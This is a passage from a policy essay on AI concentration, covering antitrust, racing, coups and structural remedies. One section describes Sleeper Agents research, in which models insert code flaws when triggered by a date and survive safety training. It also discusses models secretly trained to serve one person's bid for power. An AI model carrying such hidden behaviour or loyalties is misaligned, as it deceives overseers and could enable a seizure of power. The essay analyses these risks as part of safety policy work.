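| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

These percentages depend on the assumed range of skill, so they are not forecasts. But they show that hostility can matter as much as the number of teams. Five moderately hostile teams are about as dangerous as two completely hostile ones. A government might therefore make AI safer by improving relations between developers, without shutting any of them down.

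The model assumes that the winner takes everything and that customers don't care about safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competition can also encourage safety. Developers can look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to improve their reputations, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next AI model shows that a company can hold back despite competition, but it is weak evidence about what a company would do if it might lose the lead by pausing for a long time.

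### Why antitrust law makes cooperation harder

Agreement gets harder as the number of developers grows. If each developer has an independent 90 percent chance of accepting a proposed limit, the chance that all of them accept it is 59 percent with five developers and 12 percent with 20.

Even a few developers may hesitate to cooperate because of antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies the main obstacle in the United States as section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, whatever their effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Two developers that agreed on a minimum price to pay for safety research would probably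 be breaking the law, however good their intentions.

Felstead applies these rules to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett described:

- **Each company decides alone to pause.** There is little legal risk, because section 1 requires an agreement.
- **The companies sign a contract to pause together.** The risk is considerable, because a court could treat the contract as a restriction on output.
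- **Each company hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any company's model fails a test.** This could still look like a restriction on output, but objective tests and an independent auditor would help the companies argue for the rule of reason.
- **The law requires a pause.** Companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

The Justice Department can't remove this risk just by promising not to sue, because states and private parties can sue too. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. That December the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on how they judged cooperation between competitors.

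Developers have still managed some cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already available to the public. Felstead wants legal protection for closer cooperation, modelled on existing laws for joint research. Congress could protect the exchange of test results and accident reports without letting companies agree among themselves on how fast to develop AI, and could order a joint pause itself if it wanted one.

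### How a small group could seize power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case against concentrated control in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse an order. When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, for example, he sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers still got in and voted within hours to end it. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police officers who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

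AI could remove this protection if it did the work of those soldiers and officials. A head of state could use systems that obey him personally to replace people who might refuse his orders. Even without robot soldiers, systems that took over surveillance, planning and administration would reduce the number of people he had to persuade.

A second danger is that someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty. An executive or a skilled engineer might train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help that person take power. If the government and the army used the model, the loyalty would spread to both. The model might also pass it on to later models it helped build.

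*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that models can be trained to hide behaviour. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could create a secretly loyal model today, because serving a particular person's interests over months would be much more complicated than responding to a date.

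The third danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe is exclusive access. If AI takes over most AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in ability. The leader of the most advanced project could then have millions of copies of its best model working on cyberattacks, weapons or political strategy while everyone else used much weaker models.

Having several developers helps most with secret loyalties and exclusive access. Rivals have the skill to detect a secret loyalty and a reason to expose it, and their own models could help people defend themselves. But competition does less to stop a government from replacing its staff with AI, because the government can buy from whichever company will sell. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement the same day. OpenAI said its agreement kept similar limits, but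 a government with several possible suppliers can keep looking for one that sets none.

### One Western project or several

Some people want the United States and its allies to combine their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, in a single project. Belfield thinks a joint project would be more secure and harder to misuse. He also thinks AI is concentrated enough for governments to control. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export rules has 6 to 59. He admits his plan would make much less sense if developers found ways to build frontier models with far less compute.

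Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, disagrees with people who are confident that a single project would be safer. A single project would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but regulation might too. Its effect on racing with China is unclear. By pooling compute, the project could give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause before a dangerous step. But China might respond by combining its own developers, and American politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it harder to support a pause.

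The effect on security is also uncertain. With a single project, there would be fewer separate systems to protect, and the government could help protect them. But a single project would also be a more attractive target, and a very large one might have more employees and buildings to protect than several small ones.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western rival to expose wrongdoing, no competitive reason to sell its best systems, and a closer relationship with the US government. A law could require it to share its models and limit its political activity, but a project with that much power might later ignore the law. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good.

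That conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose a single project would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent should oppose the project, because it removes two percentage points of risk and adds five, but someone who puts it at 50 percent should support the project, because it removes ten. Forethought puts the risk from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, so people who think that risk is higher could accept most of its analysis and still favor a single project.

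The number of projects may matter less than who can join and how those projects make decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines collaboration between governments. A Forethought research note tentatively calls an international project feasible and desirable.

### What a policy can spread

Policies can separately spread income, votes, oversight, access to models and the ability to train them. The table shows how spreading each would likely affect misuse, racing and seizure of power. Entries are marked "E" if they rest on evidence and "A" if they rest on argument.

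| What the policy spreads | Misuse | Racing | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Little change (A) | Little change, or more if households rely on AI profits (A) | Little change, because a dividend gives no veto (A) |
| Votes | Depends on what the voters want (A) | Less if voters can slow every company (A) | Less with many independent voters, more if one government holds the votes (A) |
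| Oversight | Less, because outside testers find weaknesses (E) | Less if overseers can stop every developer (A) | Less if the overseers are independent (A) |
| Access to models | More, especially with open weights (E) | More if it helps rivals close the gap (A) | Less, because more people can use AI to defend themselves (A) |
| Ability to train models | More if new developers are careless or publish weights (A) | More, unless the developers trust each other (A) | Less, because no group has the only advanced system (A) |

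Only two of the fifteen entries rest on evidence, and both concern misuse. The evidence on oversight includes a 2025 case in which US government testers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Spreading the ability to train models involves the sharpest trade-off, because new developers could increase misuse and racing while making it harder for anyone to seize power. Sharing the income from AI largely avoids this trade-off but does almost nothing to prevent a coup.

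A developer that can ban people for misusing its model could also cut off opponents during a political crisis, when they would need the model most. Publishing the model's weights would prevent this, but it would also make misuse harder to stop. A compromise would be to give courts, legislatures and several independent organisations their own secure copies of the best models. These bodies could then investigate a developer or a government without needing its permission, though each additional copy would also have to be protected from theft.

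### Spreading oversight among a few developers

Several proposals would keep the number of developers small but let more people check what they do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and independent experts to check those models for secret loyalties. They also want several groups to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no leader can use those capabilities alone.

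Forethought suggests two ways to combine central control with competition. A central project could train and test the basic models, then let several companies adapt them and sell access. Alternatively, companies could keep training their own models but need a central body's approval before building a much more capable one. Forethought also suggests requiring the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. That would limit the leader's advantage, but in the racing model, a smaller advantage makes the leader less careful.

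*The Digital Gorilla* has a broader plan, which treats certain AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside the people, the state and companies. A system counts as an actor if others have to treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily avoid them. It doesn't have to be a person. One of the paper's examples is an algorithm that flagged about 200,000 legitimate British benefit claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no effective way to object, because the staff they dealt with relied on the same opaque results. Unlike South Korea's soldiers, these officials had little chance to use their own judgement.

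The plan covers five kinds of power: economic power, control of information, influence over public opinion, accepted authority and physical force. The people can check companies by striking, suing or buying elsewhere. The state can regulate, tax or break up companies, and can ban or switch off AI systems. Regulators would watch for signs that one actor was gaining too much power, such as market concentration rising above a set limit, and would intervene if they saw them. If a government used AI under emergency powers, its authority to do so would expire automatically, and an independent board could revoke it sooner.

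Most of these checks would work with only a few developers. But *The Digital Gorilla* leaves open who should be responsible when an AI system's decision causes harm. Its proposals also apply only to liberal democracies with market economies, so they offer little protection against an authoritarian state that builds its own advanced AI.

Treating AI as a separate actor could also hide who controls it, since a model that looks independent might be secretly loyal to one executive. Companies are supposed to keep AI systems in check by owning them and limiting what they can do, but that same control would let an executive misuse them. If a regulator, a court and the army all relied on one company's model, a hidden loyalty could compromise all three at once.

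Governments could reduce this risk by requiring important institutions to use models from different developers. They could also keep enough staff to work without AI and give those staff a legal right to refuse unlawful orders. These protections would cost money and make AI less efficient to use, so governments would be tempted to cut them in years without a crisis.

None of these proposals fully settles who should have the final veto. A body that can stop every developer could prevent a dangerous race, but it would also be an obvious target for a president or a company that wanted control of AI. A legislature could divide that power by letting one agency approve new models and giving the courts authority over how the government uses them. But if each body could act only within its own area, a dangerous system might keep running while they argued over which could stop it.

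## Have structural measures worked better than marginal ones in other technologies, and did they last?

A veto over AI would do little good if it failed in practice or if the next government abolished it. Other industries provide some evidence on both risks. Economists have compared the results of many antitrust remedies, and the histories of telephones, electricity and nuclear power show how long particular reforms survived. But the antitrust studies mostly measure prices and competition, and a remedy can change who is in charge without changing prices.

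### Forced sales in merger cases

Much of the evidence comes from mergers. When two companies with overlapping businesses want to combine, an agency can allow the deal on condition that they sell the overlapping part or follow rules of conduct.

The FTC (2017) reviewed 89 of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012. For 50 of them, staff interviewed companies in the market and collected seven years of sales figures from significant competitors. For another 15 orders, involving businesses such as supermarkets and funeral homes, they sent questionnaires to buyers. For the remaining 24, all in the drug industry, they used internal and public data. In the 50 orders studied in detail, the FTC counted a remedy as a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two or three years.

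Every sale of a whole business succeeded, while sales of selected assets, such as a single product line, succeeded about 70 percent of the time. A whole business comes with staff, customers and suppliers, but the buyer of selected assets has to find whatever is missing. Google DeepMind is a complete laboratory, but without Google's chips it would be closer to a set of selected assets than to a whole business.

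The FTC also found that its remedies worked for mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain. Agencies usually attach conduct rules to these mergers, such as a duty to keep supplying rivals. The FTC was judging its own decisions, but the finding is still some evidence that conduct rules can work.

The economist John Kwoka doubts that conduct rules work well, arguing that companies look for ways around any rule that goes against their interests. Kwoka (2016), in *Merger Remedies*, drew on about 50 studies of prices after mergers. Prices rose by an average of 7.1 percent where agencies had required a sale of assets and 16.0 percent where they had imposed conduct rules.

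Those averages come from only ten cases. Vita (2018), in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, points out that six involved a sale and four involved conduct rules, and that Kwoka later conceded that three of the ten did not belong. Removing one of those three cut the figure for sales to 5.6 percent. Kwoka also gave no margin of error, so the difference between the two kinds of remedy could be due to chance. Vita works for the FTC, which Kwoka was criticising, but his objection to the sample size is sound.

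Kwoka's advice on when conduct rules work is useful even without the averages. He expects them to work best with simple products, separate business units, outside monitors and technology that changes slowly. A court can appoint a monitor for an AI company, as Judge Brinkema has for Google's ad exchange, but it can't make AI change more slowly.

Remedies are less successful once a merger is complete. *Confronting Consummated Mergers* (Kwoka and Valletti, 2026) examines all 48 US enforcement actions against completed mergers from 2001 to 2023. Only two ended with a purely structural remedy, and most combined a sale with conduct rules. In 44 percent of cases, the assets companies had to sell were no longer in the market two to four years later. The assets were more likely to survive if the agency acted quickly and an established independent company bought them.

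Kwoka and Valletti conclude that agencies should block more mergers in advance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, had already said that the department should usually ask a court to block a harmful merger outright, in remarks Kwoka quotes in *Revisiting Structural Remedies*. Lina Khan, then the head of the FTC, took a similar view. The evidence on completed mergers is a good reason for the Justice Department to decide on Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face before the deal closes.

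### Breakups and conduct rules in monopoly cases

Monopoly cases are closer to what breaking up an AI company would involve, and their record is less encouraging. In *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, Crandall (2001) counted 336 civil cases that the US government had won or settled since 1890. They led to 95 structural remedies, 69 orders to license technology and 172 other conduct remedies. The structural remedies include dissolving a sardine cooperative in Maine and an association of barbers' suppliers.

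Only four or five of the 95 cases involved a single company that had reached its position without mergers or conspiracy. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic grew mostly without either, so there is little precedent for breaking them up.

Crandall examined nine major antitrust cases and found convincing benefits only in the breakup of AT&T. Standard Oil's breakup had no visible effect on prices or output, because new companies in Oklahoma, Texas and California were already taking its business. He thinks a simple regulation could have achieved everything the AT&T breakup did, but by his own account, the FCC had tried to regulate the connections between AT&T and its rivals and had failed.

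Conduct remedies did no better in ten prominent cases that *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall and Elzinga, 2002) examined. Some had no effect beyond their costs, and others probably made consumers worse off. In 1953, for example, a judge refused to split up the United Shoe Machinery Corporation, which made almost everything in one factory. Instead, he ordered it to sell machines as well as lease them, and to offer shorter leases. Its market share fell from about 85 to 62 percent in ten years, but its lease prices rose. The Supreme Court called for stronger measures, and in 1969 a lower court ordered the company to sell about a third of its assets.

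Like United Shoe, Google avoided a breakup partly because its business was hard to divide. If the conduct remedies imposed on it don't work well enough, the government may ask for a sale again years from now.

The 1956 AT&T decree is another of the ten cases. Watzinger and colleagues later found that the patents it made free to use led to more inventions, mostly outside the telephone industry. Crandall and Elzinga looked for changes in the prices and output of the products in each case, so they would have missed this benefit. Both had also consulted for Microsoft, which was fighting an antitrust suit when they wrote.

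In *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?* (2003), Crandall and Winston extended the criticism to nearly all of antitrust. They reviewed research on monopoly cases, mergers and collusion, and found no evidence that enforcement had done much for consumers or had deterred companies from harming them. The economist Jonathan Baker replied in the same journal issue that deterrence is the main benefit of enforcement and is hard to see in individual cases. He pointed to periods when the government barely enforced the antitrust laws and companies took advantage by raising prices.

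### Why a simple comparison misleads

Selection bias may distort comparisons between forced sales and conduct rules. Courts and agencies are more likely to order a sale if part of the company can survive on its own and someone wants to buy it, and they tend to use conduct rules if the business is hard to divide. If competition is also easier to restore in cases that suit a sale, forced sales will look more effective than they are.

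Suppose there are 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones. Either kind of remedy works in 80 percent of the easy cases and 30 percent of the hard ones. Courts order a sale in 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, and use conduct rules in the rest:

| Remedy | Successes in easy cases | Successes in hard cases | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sale | 64 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 70% |
| Conduct rules | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 40% |

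Forced sales appear to be far better, although the two remedies are equally effective in any given case.

The bias can also make forced sales look worse. Agencies probably demanded sales for the most worrying mergers, where prices might otherwise have risen much more. The sales may therefore have helped, even though prices in Kwoka's data rose about as much after mergers with a forced sale as after mergers in general. Similarly, United Shoe had to sell assets only after a milder remedy had disappointed, and the American shoe industry went into steep decline soon afterwards. Someone who looked only at what happened next could blame the sale for that decline.

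The studies of AT&T's patents and German worker directors largely avoid this problem, because they compare similar patents or companies that faced different rules. But each covers only one policy. The studies of many remedies lack such good comparison groups, so they can't establish whether structural measures generally work better than marginal ones.

Two narrower conclusions are more convincing: it is better to sell a whole business than parts of one, and better to act before companies combine. Selection could explain some of this evidence too, but both results also make practical sense, because a business that already runs independently has less to rebuild.

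### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. The groups that lose from a reform often keep lobbying against it after the public stops paying attention. He found that a reform is more likely to last if it creates new beneficiaries, who invest on the assumption that it will continue, and if it dismantles the institutions that supported the old system.

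Airline deregulation lasted. A 1978 law let airlines choose their own routes and fares, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled both, closed at the end of 1984. By then airlines had invested heavily in new route networks. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was less durable. It removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the congressional committees that had created those breaks kept their powers, and Congress soon raised rates and added new breaks.

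The table applies these ideas to cases from earlier sections. The last two rows are marginal measures.

| Measure | What it changed | Who gained | How long it lasted | What undid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley Authority, 1933 | Created a public power supplier | Towns and cooperatives | Still operating | Nothing so far |
| Public Utility Holding Company Act, 1935 | Broke up groups that controlled utilities | Local utilities and state regulators | 70 years | Repeal by Congress |
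| Rural electricity loans, 1935 | Financed customer-owned suppliers | Farm households | Many cooperatives still operate | Nothing so far |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Gave the government a monopoly | A federal commission | 8 years for reactors, 18 for fuel | New laws that allowed private owners |
| AT&T patent decree, 1956 | Opened existing patents to everyone | Start-ups outside telephones | Up to 17 years | The patents expired |
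| Cambridge genetics ordinance, 1977 | Gave a city a say over research | Residents | Still in force | Nothing so far |
| AT&T breakup, 1984 | Separated local and long-distance service | Long-distance and equipment rivals | 12 years as a legal rule | A new law, then mergers |
| NSFNET handover, 1995 | Replaced a public backbone with private ones | Internet providers | Still private | Mergers reduced the number of owners |
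| Human Genome Project data rules, 1996 | Made gene sequences free to use | Researchers and companies | Still free | Nothing so far |
| Telephone network leasing, 1996 | Let rivals use local networks | New telephone companies | 8 to 10 years for full leasing | Court rulings and the FCC |
| Asilomar moratorium, 1974 | Delayed some experiments | No new group | 7 months | Scientists ended it |
| GDPR, 2018 | Restricted the use of personal data | Individuals and, at first, large suppliers | Still in force | Nothing so far |

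Several of the measures that lasted created something people used regularly, such as a power supply or a free database. AT&T couldn't undo the main benefit of the 1956 decree because inventors had already used the company's patents. Publishing a model's weights would be at least as hard to reverse, which would be an advantage unless the model turned out to be dangerous.

Rules that needed constant enforcement against a powerful company were less durable. The FCC carried out the 1996 Act through more than 100 rulemakings and other actions, according to Brookings. After the AT&T breakup, companies asked the court to waive its restrictions 35 to 40 times a year. By 1993, the average unresolved request was about four years old, Crandall reports.

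The 1935 Act also needed enforcement, but it eliminated most of the holding companies that opposed it. The AT&T breakup left seven large regional companies that wanted to enter the long-distance market and had the money to lobby for a new law. Breaking up a big AI company could have the same result if it left a few rich successors under restrictions they disliked.

Marginal measures can last too. Companies have spent heavily to comply with GDPR and have hired privacy staff, so some might not welcome a repeal that helped competitors who never paid those costs.

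These cases are not a random sample, and beneficiaries are easy to identify after a reform has survived. Patashnik studied acts of Congress, while some of these measures came from courts or a city council. His account still helps identify who might defend an AI policy. Public compute would gain loyal supporters if researchers and start-ups came to depend on it, but CalCompute has no computers for them to use. Households would defend the Sanders fund if it paid them a dividend. A licensing agency's strongest supporters could be companies that already had licences and wanted to keep others out.

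### Acting early or waiting for evidence

David Collingridge described the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), using the motor car as one example. In the early 1900s, a British commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood the larger effects of cars, societies had become dependent on them.

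Collingridge wanted governments to choose policies they could easily correct and to keep alternatives available, because they will often be wrong. He did not conclude that they should always act early. His advice favours blocking the Hugging Face deal if the evidence is nearly balanced, because Nvidia could try again later. A government could also easily close a public laboratory, although it couldn't recover the money. A mistaken breakup would be much harder to reverse.

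Courts that spend years collecting evidence while the market changes do the opposite of what Collingridge recommended. The US government sued IBM in 1969 for monopolizing computers and dropped the case in 1982. By then, Crandall writes, IBM no longer sold any product it had offered in 1969. The suit may still have contributed to IBM's 1969 decision to sell software separately from its computers, which helped independent software companies. But IBM also had business reasons for that decision.

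AI models change even faster. If the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 180 in five years, the length of the Google search case. A model that cost $1 billion to train when a lawsuit began would cost about $5.5 million when the judge chose a remedy. Evidence from the start of the case about who could afford to compete would be badly out of date, although matching the newest models might still be very expensive.

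Ownership of compute changes more slowly. The hyperscalers' share rose by only eight percentage points in about two years, and data centres stay in use for much longer than that. A case about chips or cloud computing is therefore more likely to still be relevant when it ends.

Congress could save time by passing a general ban on owning both a large cloud business and a model developer. But companies would still challenge the law, as the utilities did after 1935, and a size threshold chosen today could be wrong by the time it applied.

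### What needs a law, a court or only the president

Each structural measure has a different route through the American system, and the quickest are usually also the easiest to reverse.

| Measure | Who has to act | How easily others could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup of an illegal monopoly | A federal court, after a lawsuit | On appeal before the sale, with difficulty afterwards |
| Ban on owning two stages of the supply chain | Congress | Needs another law, but officials can enforce it weakly |
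| Block on a merger | A court, unless the companies give up first | The companies can try again later |
| General duty to share compute or models | Congress | A court or regulator can narrow it |
| Public compute or laboratory | Congress or a state legislature, to provide money | Legislators can stop the funding |
| Public fund with half the votes | Congress | Needs another law, but a president could change its commissioners |
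| Government stake in one company | The president, if existing law provides the money | The government can sell |
| Golden share | The president, if the company needs an approval | The government can give it up |
| Licences for new models | Congress, or a state within its own borders | Needs another law, but officials can approve everything |
| Export controls on chips | The president's administration, under existing law | A new rule can replace them within months |

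Executive decisions can be reversed quickly, as when the Trump administration abandoned Biden's worldwide chip export rule after four months. Statutes are harder to undo because a repeal also has to pass Congress, but they depend on the officials who carry them out.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's main new institution for AI rests solely on his own decision. On 4 October 2026 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy. It will report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

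Most of the known members are senior officials. Hindustan Times lists FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor as vice-chairs. Vice President Vance and Secretary Hegseth are members, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants. Trump has said the group will also consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies.

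Besides considering mandatory incident reports, the task force will study AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times. None of these topics directly concerns who owns AI companies or compute, although Ferguson's agency enforces antitrust law. The task force's report is due about 1 February 2027.

Clayton expects oversight to develop through dialogue and has cited the way the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Those agencies can punish companies because Congress gave them that power, while the task force can only make recommendations. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised it for lacking authority from Congress. Trump or his successor could shut it down at any time. It also has no obvious beneficiaries who would fight to keep it.

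### Money, the states and the new Congress

AI companies and investors spent heavily before the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. It wants light national rules instead of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards. Leading the Future backs candidates from both parties, so the Democrats' victory doesn't show that its money was wasted.

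Owners might spend much more to stop a measure that took their shares. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had spent $102 million against a proposed California tax on billionaires, about 0.8 percent of the $13 billion the tax could cost him. At the same rate, shareholders facing a $7 trillion transfer to the Sanders fund would spend about $55 billion, more than three times the cost of the 2024 federal election. They would probably spend far less, partly because each would hope the others paid, but the stakes could justify far more than they spend now.

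Industry groups have also tried to get the federal government to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies that want a single national rule still need Congress or a series of court victories.

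A federal law that overrode the states would be structural, because it would take binding authority away from state legislatures. Oversight might improve if Congress replaced state laws with a strong federal regulator, but AI companies would answer to fewer outside bodies if nothing replaced those laws. Much would also depend on the wording, since a narrow law might remove the safety duties in California's 2025 law but leave alone the charity law that gives state attorneys general some power over OpenAI.

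Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A bill like Sanders's is therefore very unlikely to become law before Trump leaves office in January 2029. The new majority can more easily hold hearings, demand documents and push for more money for NAIRR in budget negotiations.

A compromise may be possible on licensing. Many companies and Republicans want one national rule, while many Democrats want enforceable oversight, and Amodei now supports letting the government block unsafe models. Congress could give a federal agency that power and, in return, override state laws on the same subject. The agency's veto would probably be stronger than anything a state could enforce alone. But states could no longer step in if the agency failed, and a president who could dismiss its leaders would have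 a lot of influence over which models it blocked.
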